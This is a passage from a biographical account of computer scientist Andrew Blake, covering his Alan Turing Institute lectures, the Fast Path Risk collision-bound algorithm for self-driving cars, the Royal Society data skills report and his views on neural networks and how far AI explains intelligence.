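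One is that nobody can easily show which facts drove a black box's answer. A small generative model makes a useful comparison. Suppose it has to decide whether a vehicle is a lorry or a car, on a road where 80% of vehicles are cars and the rest lorries. It assumes that 60% of lorries have a tall outline, against 5% of cars, and that 50% of lorries have an open load bed, against 10% of cars. If the two clues are independent for each type of vehicle, then for a vehicle with both, Bayes' rule gives

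$$\frac{P(\text{lorry}\mid\text{clues})}{P(\text{car}\mid\text{clues})}=\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.60}{0.05}\times\frac{0.50}{0.10}=\frac14\times 12\times 5=15.$$

The model gives a probability of about 94% that the vehicle is a lorry, and the reason is easy to see, because the height multiplied the odds by 12 and the load bed by 5. A deep neural network might give the same answer after combining millions of numbers, none of which has such a plain meaning. But somebody had to choose the small model's clues, and if tall vehicles are also the ones with load beds, multiplying the odds for both counts much the same evidence twice.

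Blake's audience had a practical reason to care how classifiers reached their predictions. In December 2015 the European Union had agreed a data protection regulation that gave people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Blake said that researchers were sometimes using generative models to explain a classifier's predictions. These explanations are only as good as the match between the generative model and the classifier.

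Wilson's talk mentioned related work by researchers at the institute, who had presented "counterfactual fairness", a way to detect bias, at a machine-learning conference in 2017. The method checks whether a program would have made the same decision about a person if they had belonged to a different group. Deleting ethnicity from a loan application does not guarantee that it would, because the applicant's postcode may depend on their ethnicity. The test needs a model of what causes what, so here too an explanatory model is used to check a trained one.

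The other weakness Blake named was the number of examples that classifiers need. A typical classifier needs many pictures to learn about cars and just as many more to learn about lorries, while a small child who already knows cars needs to see very few lorries to learn about them.

Blake gave the second lecture at the Royal Society on 8 May 2017, and BCS's *2017 Lovelace Lecture by Professor Andrew Blake, Alan Turing Institute* (2017) includes his abstract. He asked almost the same question as in 2013, but his tone had changed. In the 2013 abstract, on Microsoft's *Plenary Sessions*, he had allowed computer scientists "a bit of cautious celebration", though machine vision was still primitive compared with animal vision. The 2017 abstract began "Machine vision works nowadays". Blake wrote that trained recognisers had improved greatly through deep learning, the training of neural networks with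 many layers. He still thought both approaches had strengths, saw exciting progress in combining them, and wondered what new ways of learning might speed this up.

A large model trained on pictures and text can now often recognise a new kind of object from a handful of examples, or from a description in words. This is closer to the child with the lorries, but the earlier training may take hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, so the total number of examples has gone up. In 2024 the Alan Turing Institute still counted data efficiency among the main hurdles for large models, along with reliability and trustworthiness.

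Explaining a black box remains harder. Researchers can now trace some of the steps inside a large network, but they cannot fully explain why it produced a particular answer. They can, however, measure how far to trust it. In December 2023 Turing researchers working with the drug company Roche published a paper on one method for doing this, conformal prediction. Suppose a program gives a probability to each possible grade of a tumour, and doctors already know the correct grade for 99 test patients. The researchers look up the probability the program gave to each patient's correct grade and take the tenth lowest, say 0.3. For a new patient, the program then lists every grade to which it gives a probability of at least 0.3. As long as new patients resemble the test patients, the list will include the correct grade at least 90% of the time. The doctor can judge from the list how uncertain the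 program is.

The institute's weather research bears on Blake's larger question. Conventional forecasting uses an explanatory model that simulates the physics of the atmosphere. Turing researchers and the Met Office instead trained a program called FastNet on past observations, and by 2024 it was about as accurate as the Met Office's global simulation for temperature, humidity and pressure. This is a strong result for learning from examples, but the team was also considering training FastNet on the output of a more detailed simulation, much as the Kinect team had trained its classifier on computer graphics, and saw promise in using the two kinds of forecast together.

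### Ethics, Parliament and the press

Blake's recorded comments from these years on the social effects of machine learning are brief. In the Blackett Lecture he said that data protection, ethics and the law were changing the field along with the technology. In an undated Computing article from his time as director, *Immensely powerful machine learning has potential to predict the future*, he saw a significant role for machine learning and big data in decision-making.

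In February 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended that the government set up a Council of Data Ethics within the Alan Turing Institute to deal with conflicts between privacy, security and public benefit. Neither Blake nor the institute appears in the committee's lists of witnesses and written submissions. In April the government supported the idea of a council, according to the trade association techUK. By early 2018 the institute had a Data Ethics Group drawn from several universities, and was working with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, on a framework for decisions made by AI.

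The institute gave oral evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The contents list of the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* names the institute but not the speaker, so Blake's opinions can't be inferred from it.

The summary of the Blackett Lecture, the abstract of the Lovelace Lecture and Blake's statements on his appointment do not mention jobs or catastrophic risk from AI. This omission does not indicate his views on either subject, since he was speaking about how machines learn and what the new institute would do.

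### The institute after Blake

Blake does not figure in accounts of the institute's later troubles. In April 2024 it won £100 million of public funding over five years, and its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) described a reorganisation around fewer projects. In December 2024, 93 staff wrote to the board that they had no confidence in the executive leadership. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, demanded new leaders and a focus on defence and national security, and two months later the institute announced that its chief executive, Jean Innes, would step down. A review by UK Research and Innovation, EPSRC's parent body, then found the institute weak on strategy and value for money, according to press reports in April 2026. George Williamson, who had run a government unit that makes equipment for the intelligence agencies, took over that year. In October, Stan reported in *UK can’t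 rely on AI that could be switched off* (2026) that Williamson had made "national resilience" the main focus, including the protection of critical systems and the detection of state-backed disinformation. Some critics had wanted to wind the institute down, but on 30 November a midterm review found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

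## Industry, advisory work and later views on AI, 2018 to 2026

Two months after Blake left the Alan Turing Institute in March 2018, Samsung announced that he would chair its new AI laboratory in Cambridge. According to his own biography, he also advised the chief executive of Siemens, the German engineering group, from 2015 to 2019. He has been an AI consultant since 2017 and has founded or advised start-ups in video-conferencing, self-driving and farming technology.

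Samsung (2018) presented the laboratory as a centre for "user-centric" AI, and Blake said it would study human behaviour, including emotion recognition. Bloomberg News' *Samsung to open AI research centre in Cambridge, England* (2018) reported that it might hire up to 150 AI experts.

In about 2021, Blake wrote an article for his college, *In the next few years we will see how far portable intelligence*, in which he recalled that Samsung had asked him to build the laboratory from scratch. It was one of five new Samsung AI centres, which together had contributed to the photo and video functions of the Galaxy S21 phones. He did not say which functions came from Cambridge. During the pandemic he returned to video calls, which he had worked on at Microsoft, and looked for ways to use AI to relieve "Zoom fatigue". He speculated that portable intelligence would soon move from people's pockets to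 talking spectacles that see and label the world. Several companies now sell spectacles with cameras and voice assistants, though most people still rely on their phones.

Clare Hall gives the dates of his Samsung work as 2018 to 2022. Microsoft's profile still describes him as the laboratory's chairman, but it is evidently out of date, since it also lists him as an adviser to Siemens. It also names him as a scientific adviser to FiveAI, a British company that developed software for self-driving cars. Bosch bought the company in 2022, according to Asians in Tech's *Subramanian Ramamoorthy*, a profile of one of Blake's colleagues at FiveAI.

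### Fast Path Risk

With six colleagues at FiveAI, Blake produced his most direct work on safety. A self-driving car estimates the positions of nearby vehicles from cameras and other sensors. Every estimate has some error, so nobody can certify that a path is free of collisions, but the car can still keep the risk low. *FPR* (Blake, Bordallo and colleagues, 2018) describes the Fast Path Risk algorithm, which calculates an upper bound on the probability of a collision along each path that a separate planning program proposes. The car discards any path whose bound exceeds a chosen threshold and picks among the rest for comfort or speed.

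Suppose a path passes three parked cars and the chances of hitting them are 1%, 2% and 0.5%. If the errors in their estimated positions are independent, the chance of hitting at least one is

$$1-0.99\times0.98\times0.995=3.465\%.$$

Adding the three chances gives 3.5%. The sum is never too low, and it is close to the true figure when the risks are small. It can be far too high for dangerous paths, but the car should reject those anyway. For example, two obstacles with a 60% chance each give a true risk of 84% and a sum of 120%.

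Adding also saves work when there are many paths. If the obstacles were single points, the program could add up the probabilities of all their possible positions on one map and use that map for every path. The risk of a path would then be the map's total within the area the car sweeps as it drives.

A car can hit the corner of a van whose centre lies well outside the car's path. The exact method therefore widens the swept area to allow for the obstacle's shape, but it has to do this separately for each pair of path and obstacle. With 200 paths and 50 obstacles, that makes 10,000 calculations.

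Blake and his colleagues avoided this with what they called the "convolution trick". For an obstacle $B$ in a given position and a swept area $A$, they replaced the yes-or-no question of whether the two overlap with a number:

$$\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(B)}+\frac12\sum_{\text{crossings}}\frac{1}{\sin\theta}.$$

The fraction is the share of the obstacle inside the swept area. The sum runs over the points where the two outlines cross, and $\theta$ is the angle of each crossing. If the obstacle lies entirely inside the swept area, the fraction is 1. If it lies partly inside, the outlines cross at least twice, and since $1/\sin\theta$ is never less than 1, the crossings contribute at least 1. The number is therefore at least 1 whenever there is a collision, so its average over the obstacle's possible positions is at least the probability of hitting it. The argument does not apply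 to an obstacle large enough to cover the whole swept area, but a path is normally much longer than a vehicle.

This number is useful because both parts of it separate into a factor for the path and a factor for the obstacle. The program can therefore combine all the obstacles in two maps, one of their areas and one of their outlines, each blurred according to the uncertainty in the obstacles' positions. Convolution is the mathematical name for this kind of blurring. If $G$ is the map of areas and $H$ the map of outlines, with the factor of one half included, the bound for a path is

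$$F=\int_A G+\int_{\partial A}H,$$

where $\partial A$ is the edge of the swept area. The 50 obstacles take about 50 steps to put on the maps and the 200 paths take one step each, or 250 steps in all. In general, the work grows with $N+K$ for $N$ paths and $K$ obstacles, where the exact method needs $N\times K$ calculations.

This fast method somewhat overestimates the number of collisions. If a parked car lies half inside the swept area and the outlines cross twice at right angles, it gives 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, although there can be only one collision.

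The largest test used 7,481 bird's-eye views of traffic scenes from KITTI, a public dataset. The researchers generated 240,498 paths and assumed that the position of every vehicle had an error with a standard deviation of 0.7 metres. The bound was on average 2.7 times the exact risk, and for 93% of the paths it was between 1 and 10 times the exact risk. Fast Path Risk was more than three times as fast as the exact calculation for the first path in a scene and about a hundred times as fast for later paths, which took 10 milliseconds each. At that rate, calculating 200 paths one after another would still take two seconds.

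They also tried the algorithm on an aerial view of a car park with 35 cars, this time with an error of 0.3 metres. The bound ranged from below 1 in 100,000 for paths that stayed well away from the cars to above 1 in 100 for those that passed through a narrow gap.

Overestimating the risk makes the car cautious. If the bound is three times too high, a threshold of 1 in 1,000 keeps the real risk below 1 in 3,000. But the car may also reject every path when one of them is safe enough, a failure that roboticists call the "frozen robot". The method makes this more likely by treating every place an obstacle might occupy during a short interval as dangerous for the whole interval. A vehicle that will cross the path after the car has passed therefore still adds to the estimated risk.

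The bound is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. Blake and his colleagues assumed that the car knows its own position and the shapes of the obstacles, and that the errors in the obstacles' positions are independent. The bound holds even without independence, because the chance that at least one of several things happens cannot exceed the sum of their chances. However, the distribution of each obstacle's possible positions must be correct. The tests could not check this, because the researchers chose the errors and used the same ones to calculate the exact risk.

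An obstacle that the sensors miss does not appear on the maps. Blake and colleagues estimated the risk of a missed detection at around 1 in 1,000 for the best systems of the time, and hoped that combining different sensors and successive images would reduce it. A missed obstacle causes a crash only if it is in the way, but the actual risk of a path may still be much higher than a calculated risk of 1 in 100,000.

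Later work supports the worry about excessive caution, at least in racing. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (Weiss and Behl, 2025) compares several ways of estimating risk in 446 overtaking manoeuvres from a Formula One simulation. Two methods that add up probabilities were wrong by an average of 13.5 and 39.8 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for the paper's own method. The paper mentions Fast Path Risk only as a method for static obstacles and does not test it. Its error could be quite different, because it adds up risks over obstacles, whereas the tested methods add them up over successive moments.

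Fast Path Risk is also a practical answer to Blake's old question about models and examples. A trained network can find the vehicles, and an explicit model then calculates how the network's uncertainty affects the risk of the car's path. An engineer can calculate how much a particular van adds to that risk, even if nobody can explain how the network found it.

### Data science skills and the Royal Society

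Blake also chaired the working group behind the Royal Society's *Dynamics of data science skills* (2019). The society commissioned Burning Glass Technologies to analyse millions of British job adverts from 7,500 websites. The group compared adverts from 2013 with those from the twelve months to June 2018.

| Type of job | Adverts, 2013 | Adverts, 2017–18 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | 768 | 10,655 | 1,287% |
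| Data engineer | 1,213 | 6,699 | 452% |
| Economist | 2,185 | 2,929 | 34% |
| Statistician | 1,597 | 2,128 | 33% |
| All advanced data roles | 8,157 | 27,033 | 231% |
| All jobs requiring data skills | 736,611 | 996,262 | 35% |
| All jobs | 6.7 million | 9.2 million | 36% |

The 231% rise became the headline, but the bottom rows show that demand for data skills in general grew no faster than the job market. The rapid growth was in specialist jobs, and data scientists and data engineers accounted for about four-fifths of the increase. The working group acknowledged that some of the increase may have come from employers relabelling existing jobs as "data science". Northern Ireland had the fastest growth, at 563%, but that was from only 46 adverts to 305, while London had 58% of the adverts that gave a location.

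The group wanted schools to teach data skills across the curriculum and asked for reform of post-16 education within ten years. It also recommended wider access to public data and computing power, and more jobs shared between universities and companies, which it called "braided careers". Its example was John Tukey, an early advocate of data analysis who worked at both Bell Labs and Princeton.

Blake was blunter in the Royal Society's *Growing demand for data science leaves Britain vulnerable to skills shortages* (2019). He spoke of "chronic supply issues" that required "radical action", and said that A-levels did not give young people a broad enough range of skills. His claim about supply went further than the evidence, because job adverts measure what employers want, not how many qualified people there are. His own group wrote that the gap between supply and demand was very hard to estimate.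 Blake also warned that hiring by technology giants was causing an exodus of researchers from universities. He was then chairing a new laboratory for one of those companies.

At the Royal Society, he chaired the committee for computer science from November 2020 to October 2022 and a search panel from January 2025 to September 2026. He sits on its Physical Sciences Awards Committee until the end of 2026 and on a committee for the Faraday Discovery Fellowships until December 2027. The fellows of Clare Hall elected him Vice-President of the college, a post he took up in August 2024.

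### Neural networks and research money

In the April 2024 interview with Galanos, Blake recalled how unfashionable AI had been. Even at Microsoft, he said, he and his colleagues did not think it safe to use the term until about 2010. He used to say "computer vision" because it sounded more sensible, and now says "AI vision" because it draws a bigger audience.

Blake admitted that he had misjudged neural networks. He said that most people, "including me", had sidelined Geoffrey Hinton for decades, and that Hinton's work had looked like a "crazy kind of obsession". He added that mathematically minded researchers found Hinton's intuitive thinking hard to follow, and that only a few people, such as Chris Williams and David MacKay, could interpret it for them.

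There had also been a mathematical reason for doubt. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple networks could not do some basic things. For example, a single output unit that adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold cannot fire only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each weight must exceed the threshold for the unit to fire when only that input is on, and the threshold cannot be negative, or the unit would fire with both inputs off. The two weights together therefore also exceed the threshold, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

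According to Blake, Hinton and others saw that one extra layer made the proofs irrelevant. One unit in that layer can detect that at least one input is on, and another can detect that both are. The output unit fires when the first unit fires and the second does not. Researchers still needed a practical way to train the extra layer, and then decades of growth in data and computing power, so Blake's scepticism was more reasonable at the time than it looks now.

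Blake concluded that most public research money should go to good people who are left to get on with their research, because nobody can guess which ideas will succeed. He was siding with the biologist Paul Nurse, a Nobel laureate, in a debate about how UK Research and Innovation should spend its budget, at a time when the government was looking for a new head for the organisation. The Oxford physician John Bell wanted it to choose more of the topics. Blake accepted that governments also need some strategic research, but thought they should select it carefully.

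Hinton's career shows what this policy can achieve, but it is one success, and nobody has counted the researchers who spent thirty years on an idea that failed. Blake also gave a counterexample, crediting Edinburgh's strength in language research to the Alvey programme, which the British government set up in the 1980s to promote chosen areas of computing.

Blake mentioned AI safety only in passing, without discussing the risks of AI or how governments should regulate it. The government's 2023 AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park, and he was amused that officials were now praising his old supervisor Donald Michie as a pioneer of AI after ignoring him for decades.

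### Has AI explained intelligence?

Blake claimed in the interview that AI researchers had won the race to understand intelligence. "We have beaten the neuroscientists into a pulp", he said. His evidence was *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons (he said 306). Biologists know its genes and complete wiring diagram, but after decades of study they still cannot explain how it works. A human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons, and no two people have the same wiring. Blake therefore doubted that tracing the brain's connections would help explain intelligence. Meanwhile, machines had learned to write essays and answer questions on a broad range of topics.

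The problem with this argument is that AI fails the same test. Engineers know every weight in a neural network, can record everything that happens inside it, and can rerun it with a single number changed, yet they still face the black-box problem that Blake described in 2016. Biologists have much less information about the worm, because its wiring diagram does not show the strength of each connection, and its neurons also communicate through chemicals that spread outside the mapped connections.

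In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how one of the company's language models named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal activity representing Texas that led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that it had identified the state before naming the capital. But the researchers could satisfactorily explain the model's behavior for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

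Wiring diagrams have also turned out to be more useful than Blake allowed. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues built an artificial network with the connections of the fruit fly's motion-vision system. They did not know how strong the connections were, so they estimated the strengths by training the network to detect motion. The model's neurons then responded much as real ones had in other laboratories' experiments. The method needed both the diagram and the training, which is close to the combination of models and learning that Blake had hoped for in machine vision.

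The best defence of Blake is that one can explain an ability without knowing what every part does. Natural selection explained why animals have eyes long before anyone understood the retina. Similarly, AI researchers can say how to produce a machine that answers questions, and they can change the data or the training to find out which factors matter, whereas neuroscientists have no such method for producing a brain.

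But a method that works in machines may not be how intelligence works in nature. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so their success does not explain how people learn so much from so little. Near the end of the interview, Blake described AI more cautiously, as "going a long way towards explaining" intelligence, which is easier to defend.
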